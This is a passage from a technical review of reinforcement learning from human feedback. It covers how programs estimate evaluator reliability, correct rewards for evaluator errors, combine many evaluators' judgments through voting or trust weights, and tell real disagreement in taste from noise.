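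Policy shaping can still work well with ordinary people. Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to judge recorded Pac-Man games, then trained a separate agent on each person's feedback, with $C$ set to 0.7 for everyone. On one board, these agents averaged 462 points over the course of learning, compared with 444 with a simulated teacher and 426 with no teacher. On another, the averages were 413, 372 and 354. Human feedback worked better partly because the simulated teacher marked any move that differed from its own winning strategy as wrong, while people accepted several good strategies. The experiment used only one value of $C$, so it doesn't show how much estimating $C$ for each person would have improved the results.

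The wording of the instructions also affected how useful the feedback was. When Cederborg and colleagues told people that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval, their feedback was less useful (447 and 371 points) than when they were told it would treat silence as a sign that it could have done better (459 and 410 points).

### Estimating reliability while the agent learns

*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) removes the need to know $C$ in advance. It estimates $C$ by comparing the evaluator's feedback with the agent's own experience of the game. The estimate goes up when the evaluator approves of actions that have worked well.

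The method, called expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps. First it estimates $P_1$, the probability that an action is the best one, from the agent's experience and the labels together. Then it updates the consistency:

$$C = \frac{P_1 h^+ + (1-P_1)\,h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

Here $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the numbers of approvals and disapprovals. The new $C$ changes the weight of the labels in the next estimate of $P_1$, and the two steps repeat until the values converge.

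Suppose an action has eight approvals and two disapprovals. The calculation starts from $C = 0.5$, which gives the labels no weight, so $P_1$ comes entirely from the agent's experience. If $P_1$ is 0.9, the first update gives $C = (0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 2)/10 = 0.74$, and further rounds bring it to about 0.8. If $P_1$ is 0.1, the first update gives 0.26 and $C$ settles near 0.2. The same ten labels can come from a reliable evaluator or from one who is usually wrong, and only the agent's experience distinguishes the two.

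An agent that has learned nothing is a poor reference. With four equally likely actions, $P_1$ starts at 0.25, and the same arithmetic takes $C$ to about 0.2, even if the evaluator is right. Yamagata and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the estimates of $C$ over many states and giving little weight to states where the agent's value estimates are still close to zero. Older estimates of $C$ gradually lose weight, so $C$ can follow slow changes in the evaluator.

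In a small Pac-Man game, the estimates of consistency, $C$, for eight simulated trainers converged on their true values, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Yamagata and colleagues also trained agents with one trainer at a time. A trainer with a consistency of 0.2 was about as useful as one with 0.8, because the agent can reverse the labels when its estimate of $C$ indicates that most are wrong. Trainers with a consistency close to 0.5 were the least useful. When the program assumed 0.8 for every trainer instead of estimating $C$, the less reliable trainers severely harmed learning.

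These trainers were easy to check against the game because Yamagata and colleagues had built them from an agent trained on the same game reward. A real evaluator might disagree with that reward for good reasons. The program would then estimate a low $C$ even though the reward was at fault. Yamagata and colleagues suggest examining both the trainer and the reward function when the estimate is low. TAMER agents have no reward other than the trainer's feedback, so they couldn't use this method.

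The method also gives each trainer a single $C$ for the whole game. A trainer who is wrong about walls and right about everything else would get a fairly high $C$, and the agent would trust them about walls too. Yamagata and colleagues propose estimating $C$ separately for groups of states, but didn't test this. It would require enough feedback in each group, and the method already needs repeated labels for the same action in the same state. In a game like Find Treasure, where the agent sees images that are rarely identical, the method would first need a way to determine which situations count as the same.

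*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends the method to track the uncertainty of each estimate of $C$. It also requests feedback only on the actions the agent is least sure about, which sped up learning in most of the tasks. Fewer questions might tire an evaluator less, but these trainers were also simulated.

### Correcting for known error rates

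If developers know how often an evaluator passes failures and fails successes, they can adjust the rewards directly. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* for agents that carry out tasks on a computer desktop. Their evaluator was a vision-language model (a program that interprets images and text) that judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task.

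Let $e_-$ be the share of failures that the evaluator passes and $e_+$ the share of successes that it fails. If $\tilde{r}$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the corrected reward is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

Suppose the evaluator passes 10% of failures and fails 30% of successes. The corrected reward is then $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$ for a pass and $-0.1/0.6$, or about -0.17, for a fail. A real success averages $0.7 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times 0.17$, which is 1, and a real failure averages 0, as they should.

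Sumyk and Kosovan trained some agents on all three operating systems together and others on one system each. The table shows the share of benchmark tasks the agents completed.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original agent | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Shared agent, raw rewards | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Shared agent, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
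| Separate agents, raw rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Corrected rewards did better in every comparison, though the correction probably didn't change which behaviour earned the higher reward. For the separate agents, it subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another. If the error rates are constant, an agent that succeeds more often already gets more passes, so the same behaviour earns the higher reward with or without the correction. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change makes no difference in expectation, though it can affect training stability. Either stability or chance could explain the improvement, since the table doesn't report variation between runs.

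The correction can change which behaviour ranks highest if error rates differ between behaviours and the program has the rate for each. Suppose an agent in Find Treasure succeeds in 50% of episodes when it searches along the walls and in 40% when it searches through the middle. An evaluator who dislikes walls marks 40% of the successful wall searches as failures but makes no other mistakes. Only 30% of wall searches then pass, so searching through the middle looks better. Dividing that 30% by 0.6, the share of successful wall searches the evaluator passes, restores the true 50%. Applying a single error rate to all searches would leave the two in the wrong order.

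Estimating separate error rates takes a lot of calibration data. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks, with true success labels, to estimate the rates for each operating system. A person can't judge thousands of extra episodes. If an evaluator misses 30% of successes, watching 100 known successes would measure that rate to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error), and ten would measure it to within about 14. In Find Treasure, watching 100 successes and 100 failures could take up to 50 minutes, five times as long as the guidance session, and would cover only one kind of search.

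The error rates can also change as the evaluator gets tired or the agent behaves in new ways, which would require more calibration. When an evaluator is close to guessing, the correction's denominator is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every remaining error. With a denominator of 0.1, the difference between a pass and a fail is 10 points instead of 1.

Calibration also requires knowing which episodes really succeeded. In a game, the score can show this, but then the agent could usually learn from the score directly. On tasks without a score, another person has to provide the true labels, and they may have biases of their own.

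## Combining the judgments of several evaluators

If 50 people judge an agent and only one dislikes wall-following, the dislike shows up as a difference from the others, and averaging shrinks it. More labels from that one person could not reveal or reduce the bias. Averaging helps more when the evaluators make different mistakes, and it only makes sense if they want the same thing from the agent.

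### Pooling, majority votes and averaged votes

The simplest way to combine evaluators' judgments is to pool all their comparisons into one dataset and fit one reward model. Another way is to collect many judgments of each pair and reduce them to one label. Majority voting keeps only the winner, while averaging keeps the share of votes.

Suppose 30 out of 50 judgments favour behaviour A, 12 favour B and 8 are ties. Majority voting records a label of 1, meaning A is better. Averaging counts each tie as half a vote and records $(30 + 4)/50 = 0.68$, which is called a soft label. In the Bradley-Terry model, 0.68 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.75. A label of 1 corresponds to no finite gap, so the loss keeps falling as the model moves the rewards of A and B further apart. Majority voting also treats a 26-24 split like a unanimous vote, while averaging gives it a label of 0.52, which corresponds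 to a gap of about 0.08.

If all 50 people had labelled the same pair, pooling would give the same result as averaging, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the average of the labels. The two methods differ for GUIDE's recordings because each evaluator watched a different agent. Someone whose agent kept getting stuck supplied many labels about walls and few about approaching the treasure. A pooled model's predictions about walls therefore depend mostly on the people whose agents got stuck most often. Voting counts everyone equally on every pair, but it needs judgments from people who never saw the pair.

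### Pref-GUIDE Voting

Ji and Chen get the missing judgments from reward models. Their second method, Pref-GUIDE Voting, works as follows:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each of the 50 evaluators with Pref-GUIDE Individual.
2. Take a recording of one evaluator's session and form pairs within windows of ten, as before, but ignore the evaluator's ratings.
3. For each pair, have all 50 models predict the reward of both behaviours. A model adds 1 to the count $c$ if it predicts a higher reward for A, 0 if it predicts a higher reward for B, and 0.5 if the predictions are closer than the tie threshold.
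4. Use $c/50$ as the soft label for the pair.
5. Train a new reward model on the soft labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, and use it in the post-guidance phase.

A ten-minute recording with 1,200 ratings produces 1,191 windows and nearly 54,000 pairs, counting repeats. The person who made the recording now has one vote in 50 on each pair. In the earlier example, a cursor left at 0.8 produced up to 90 labels in favour of pushing against a wall. When votes are combined, the same lapse can only affect that evaluator's model, which moves a soft label by at most 0.02.

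The votes are predictions, though, and some are about behaviour the person never judged. If someone's agent never got near the treasure, their model still produces a vote on how to approach it. Such votes might be close to random, which would pull the soft label towards 0.5. They might also share an error if networks trained in the same way produce similar predictions for unfamiliar situations.

Ji and Chen show four pairs from Find Treasure as a check. The votes favoured exploring the maze over stalling near the start, and moving towards a treasure the agent had already seen over moving away from it. When both agents were exploring, the votes showed no strong preference. These judgments are sensible, but four examples can't show how often the votes were wrong.

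#### Results

Pref-GUIDE Voting performed best in all three games, both for the agents of the 15 evaluators with the highest test scores and for the agents of all 50. More evaluators' agents also reached each score milestone with Voting. In Find Treasure, it removed Pref-GUIDE Individual's weakness with mixed evaluators.

In the two maze games, agents trained on the votes also outperformed agents trained on expert-written rewards, which were based on exploration and distance to the target. Bowling had no such comparison. Ji and Chen had treated the expert-written rewards as an approximate upper bound on what hand-written rewards could achieve. The result shows that the votes provided a useful training signal, although a better-designed reward might have done better.

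Voting also uses far more data than GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE Individual. In the maze games, its labels draw on 50 ten-minute sessions, or more than eight hours of feedback, while the other two methods train each agent's reward model on ten minutes. Part of the improvement could come from the extra hours rather than the extra people. Nobody has tested eight hours of feedback from one person, though by the earlier arithmetic comparing one evaluator with 50, the extra hours would reduce that person's noise but not their bias.

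Pooling is a fairer comparison because it uses the same eight hours. Voting beat pooling in both maze games. The article contradicts itself on Bowling, where pooling did better according to the text, but voting consistently outperformed the alternatives according to a figure caption. Ji and Chen think pooling suffers because different people's labels conflict. That would fit a win for pooling in Bowling, where the ratings were less obviously inconsistent. Majority voting did worse than averaging the votes in all three games. These tests used only the top 15 evaluators' agents.

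#### Fifteen evaluators or fifty

Voting worked about equally well with the top 15 and with all 50, while the other methods that used human feedback did better with the top 15. Ji and Chen conclude that voting makes an agent's performance depend less on the quality of one person's feedback.

It isn't clear how many models voted in the top-15 condition. The description of the method specifies 50, but the discussion refers to a reward model trained on just the top 15. If all 50 voted both times, both groups of agents learned from the same voters, so similar results are unsurprising. The results would still usefully show that a weak evaluator's agent can catch up with help from other people's feedback, but not that 50 mixed evaluators judge as well as 15 good ones.

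Ji and Chen also counted how many of the winning votes came from each group:

| Evaluators by test score | Share of evaluators | Bowling | Find Treasure | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 30% | 30.78% | 29.85% | 30.96% |
| Middle 20 | 40% | 39.22% | 40.38% | 40.08% |
| Bottom 15 | 30% | 30.00% | 29.77% | 28.96% |

Each group's share is close to its size. Ji and Chen take this as evidence of balanced influence, and suggest that voting dilutes the noise from less consistent evaluators. But noisy models should pick the losing option more often, which would lower their group's share. If models had picked the winning option 80% of the time in the top group, 70% in the middle group and 60% in the bottom group, the top group's share would have been 34% and the bottom group's 26%.

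The equal shares have at least two possible explanations. Most votes may have been nearly even, so a poor model would win about as often as a good one. Or the low scorers' models may have been about as good as the others on these pairs, and their agents may have done worse mainly because those agents had learned less during the human phase. The distribution of the soft labels would help to separate these explanations, since nearly even votes would produce labels close to 0.5.

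### Learning how far to trust each evaluator

Giving evaluators equal votes is reasonable when nobody knows who is reliable, but how often they agree gives some evidence of this. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) recommends the Spectral Meta-Learner, which estimates each person's reliability from how their labels vary together with everyone else's. If people make independent mistakes, those who agree more with the rest are probably more accurate and deserve more weight. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) combined approvals and disapprovals from several imperfect trainers more accurately than majority voting and two other methods.

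Erskine and colleagues extend Advise to several trainers, each with their own consistency. If a trainer with a consistency of 0.8 approves of an action and one with 0.6 disapproves, the approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by 4 and the disapproval divides them by 1.5, so the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. The agent's own experience of the game again helps show which trainers are usually wrong. Without a game reward, a program can only compare the evaluators with one another.

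Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, address that case with a method called TriTrust-PBRL. It learns one reward function $R$ for everyone and a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each expert $k$:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(R_A-R_B)}}$$

If A's reward is higher by 2, an expert with a trust of 1 should choose A 88% of the time, one with a trust of 0 half the time, and one with a trust of -1 12% of the time. The method fits the reward function and all the trust values together by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss, summed over every expert's labels.

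Each label shifts an expert's trust in proportion to the reward gap and to how surprising the label was. Suppose the current reward puts A above B by 2 and an expert's trust is 0. Choosing A raises the expert's trust, and choosing B lowers it by the same amount. If an expert guesses, these changes cancel out on average and their trust stays near zero. An expert who is consistently wrong ends up with negative trust, and the program then learns from the reverse of their labels.

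Experts don't need to label the same pairs, since the shared reward function connects their judgments. To keep the values from growing without limit, Hosseini and colleagues rescale them so that the largest has a size of 1. They also give less weight to experts whose trust is close to zero.

With only one expert, this rescaling sets the trust to 1, which leaves the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The method then learns whatever that person prefers, even if they are wrong every time.

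#### When the reward comes out backwards

If every reward and every trust value changes sign, the products in the formula stay the same, and so do all the predicted choices. It is therefore impossible to tell from the labels alone whether most experts usually pick the better option or the worse one. An agent trained on a reward with the wrong sign would learn the worst behaviour it could find.

Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with a reward of zero for everything and equal trust in every expert. The first update works like an equal vote, and later updates raise trust in the experts who agree with the result. The researchers compared this with starting from large random rewards, using 200 runs for each mixture of four simulated experts. The mixtures included "reversed" experts, who tend to choose the worse behaviour, and "random" experts, who guess.

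| Experts | Correct direction, large random start | Correct direction, zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

Starting from zero therefore makes the method follow the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Hosseini and colleagues also tried every mixture of reliable, reversed and random experts in a group of ten. The method found the correct direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones. It did little better than chance when the numbers were equal, and usually failed when reversed experts were more common. Random experts had little effect on this pattern, so three reliable experts can be enough if two are reversed and the other five are random.

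#### Tests on simulated robots

Hosseini and colleagues then trained agents with three reliable experts and one reversed expert, again simulated. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL agents succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on the true reward. A standard method that trusts all labels equally stayed near zero. Other methods were designed to catch individual wrong labels rather than a person who is always wrong, and the best of them reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate. On a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best alternative at most 570. The differences between methods were smaller when the fourth expert guessed at random instead.

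A reversed expert was often more useful than a random one. With 500 comparisons on a walking task, two reliable experts and three random ones produced a score of 263. Replacing one of the random experts with a reversed one raised the score to 533. The gap had closed by 3,000 comparisons. Each score is an average of only five runs.

Real evaluators are rarely wrong about everything, unless they misread which end of the cursor's scale meant "good". An evaluator whose only bias is a dislike of walls agrees with the others about most behaviour and gets a positive trust value, so their labels about walls keep their usual meaning. Hosseini and colleagues tested a milder kind of inconsistency with an expert who randomly switched between reliable and reversed answers. The trust value settled near zero when the expert reversed half of the answers, and became slightly positive when the expert reversed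 a quarter. A single trust value can reduce such a person's influence, but it can't separate their good judgments from their bad ones. Hosseini and colleagues leave trust that varies with the situation to future work.

### When the evaluators share their mistakes

Adding evaluators reduces error only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Suppose most people in Find Treasure take two seconds to react, while the program assumes one. All 50 reward models would tend to penalise turning back after a wrong turn, and their votes would agree. A trust-weighted method would give the lowest trust to the few people with fast reactions. The 50-person majorities that taught a simulated robot to run when its task was to walk also agreed on the wrong behaviour.

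Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish a shift shared by all raters from correlated errors. A shared shift, such as the 3 percentage points in the earlier example of a tired evaluator, stays the same size however many raters take part. Correlated errors make the average less precise without changing this shift, so the same number of raters provides less information.

Survey statisticians measure that loss with the Kish design effect. If $N$ people work in groups of $n$ and $\rho$ is the correlation between two people in the same group, the effective number of independent people is

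$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where the members of a group might work for the same contractor on the same schedule. If the correlation within groups is 0.1, the denominator is 20.9, and the 1,000 raters count as about 48 independent ones. If half of the raters prefer A, the standard error of that share is about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if all 1,000 were independent.

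Recruiting more people into the same groups hardly helps. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) starts from the same variance formula and works out how many judgments $n$ a single group must supply to be worth $n_0$ independent ones:

$$n = \frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1-n_0\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, nine judgments equal five independent ones, 81 equal nine, and no number equals ten. Five groups can therefore never be worth more than 50 independent people, and doubling each group from 200 to 400 only raises the effective number from 48 to 49. Splitting the original 1,000 people into ten groups of 100 raises the effective number to 92.

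These examples depend heavily on the correlation, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say nobody has measured directly among people who label data for language models. The available evidence is mixed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* checked votes on chatbot answers from Arena, a public comparison site, and found that correlation within prompts increased the variance by less than 0.1% in nearly every comparison. But few votes on the site share a prompt, so this kind of correlation had little chance to increase the variance. The check also did not measure correlation among people who share an employer, a set of instructions or an interface.

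*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found much stronger correlation among AI judges. It measured the errors of nine language models from seven model families, mostly on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The panel's majority vote did not meaningfully beat the best single judge on any dataset. By the Kish formula, nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones when the average correlation between their errors is about 0.44. People may make more varied mistakes than language models, so this figure shouldn't be applied to human evaluators. It is more relevant to projects that replace human evaluators with several language models.

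The 50 GUIDE evaluators all used the same interface, and the program applied the same assumed delay to each of them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 8.5 independent evaluators, which is still much better than one but fewer than the 50 assumed in the earlier example.

### When consensus is the wrong target

Averaging assumes that the evaluators share a goal and differ only in how well they judge whether the agent is achieving it. That is reasonable in Find Treasure, where everyone is supposed to help the agent find the treasure. But if the agent is a walking aid, half of its users might want it to save energy while the other half want it to keep them as steady as possible. The average reward would then favour a compromise that might suit nobody. Averaging the scores of the three psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers creates a similar problem, because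 the result corresponds to a standard that none of them held.

Methods that estimate reliability from agreement can make this worse. *NUTMEG* (2025) points out that they treat the consensus as correct and disagreement as error, so they may discard valid labels from minority groups. It uses each person's group membership to remove noise while keeping systematic differences between groups. Chhan and colleagues instead use the labels themselves to look for minorities, whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's labels is appropriate only if everyone shares an underlying goal. If the users who want a steady walk were outnumbered, a negative trust value would reverse their labels and train the walking aid to make them less steady.

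#### Taste or noise

A 50-50 split between A and B can arise in very different ways. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three:

- Everyone chooses at random each time.
- Half the people always prefer A, and the other half always prefer B.
- Nobody has a preference, but the interface forces them to choose.

They prove that anonymous choices between two options can't tell these cases apart, however many labels a project collects. Asking the same person again identifies the second case. Let $D_{\text{diff}}$ be the probability that two different people give different answers, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the probability that one person gives different answers on two occasions. Then

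$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement between people. When everyone chooses at random, both probabilities are 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0. When half the people always prefer A and half always prefer B, two different people disagree half the time but nobody changes their own answer, so $\tau$ is 1. To identify people with no preference, the interface has to let them say so.

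In the robot-clip study described earlier, people changed about 24% of their good-or-bad ratings when they saw the same clips again. If two different people had disagreed on 34% of the clips, $\tau$ would be 0.2, and most of the disagreement would be noise.

Saravanan and colleagues base a rule on these measurements. If many people have no preference, the program should ask again or leave the pair out. If most people have a preference, the program should learn separate preferences when $\tau$ is high and average them when $\tau$ is low. They tested the rule on simulated data built to match their assumptions, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real disagreement falls into each category.

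The GUIDE recordings can't support this analysis because each person watched a different agent, nobody deliberately rated the same clip twice, and a cursor in the middle of the scale could mean indifference or inattention. Pref-GUIDE Voting averages out the disagreement between evaluators without testing whether any of it was lasting. Averaging this way is defensible only because the game has a fixed goal.

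Repeating a question also doesn't separate taste from every kind of error. Random lapses show up as changed answers even within a session. But if an evaluator is tired both times, tiredness can affect both answers in the same way and look like a lasting preference. Repeating the question on another day helps remove this effect, but a misunderstanding of the instructions or a habit of reacting late would persist. So Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that all lasting disagreement should be preserved.

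Someone still has to decide what the lasting part means. One reasonable test is whether the person would stand by the judgment once it was explained to them. A user who wants a slower, steadier walk would probably stand by that preference. An evaluator would not stand by ratings that arrived a second late and penalized the wrong action, or by ratings recorded because they left the cursor at 0.8 while looking away.

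#### A few reward models instead of one

Fitting a separate reward model to each user preserves individual preferences, but each model then has the problems of learning from a single person. Kim and colleagues propose a compromise for robots such as powered exoskeletons, where a company may have to test every policy before releasing it. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a few groups and learns one reward model for each group.

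PREC first trains a network on unlabelled recordings from all users to predict how each action changes the robot's state. This gives it a useful description of the robot's behaviour. It then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward model best predicts their "good" and "bad" labels and refitting each group's model to its members' labels. Labels from users outside the group also count, at 5% of the normal weight, which keeps a small group's model from overfitting. Finally, PREC trains one policy per group.

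Assigning a user to a group takes much less data than learning their reward function from scratch. Suppose that one group's model gives a typical label from this user a probability of 0.7 and another's gives it 0.6. The evidence favours the first group by less than 5 to 1 after ten labels, and by $(0.7/0.6)^{50}$, or about 2,200 to 1, after 50. Within a group, users' random lapses partly cancel, while their shared preference remains.

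Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as energy efficiency, steadiness and regularity of gait. With 50 labels per user, PREC sorted the users into five groups with a silhouette score of 0.54, where 1 means perfectly separated groups and about 0 means overlapping ones. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had direct access to the three qualities.

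Kim and colleagues found that, with 50 or 100 labels per user depending on the robot, policies for three or five groups of users satisfied users better than one pooled policy or 30 individual ones. This held for the average user and for the worst-off 30%, and it mostly held when the researchers added noise that changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

The best choice depended on how much each person had labelled. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, grouping users clearly beat both individual models and a pooled policy overall with 10 to 50 labels per user, although the pooled policy did well for the worst-off users when labels were scarce. Individual models improved steadily with more labels and had the highest average satisfaction at 500. From 100 to 500 labels, the pooled policy became much worse for the worst-off users, which Kim and colleagues attribute to increasingly conflicting preferences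 in the pooled data.

The scripted users make the problem easier than it would be with people, because their tastes never change and the added noise doesn't differ systematically between users. With real evaluators, PREC could group people who react slowly as readily as people who like a steady walk, since both produce a consistent pattern of labels. The company also has to choose the number of groups, and a user with an unusual taste gets whichever policy fits them least badly. The company could check whether a group is based on errors by comparing members' reaction times or showing them the same recordings on another day.
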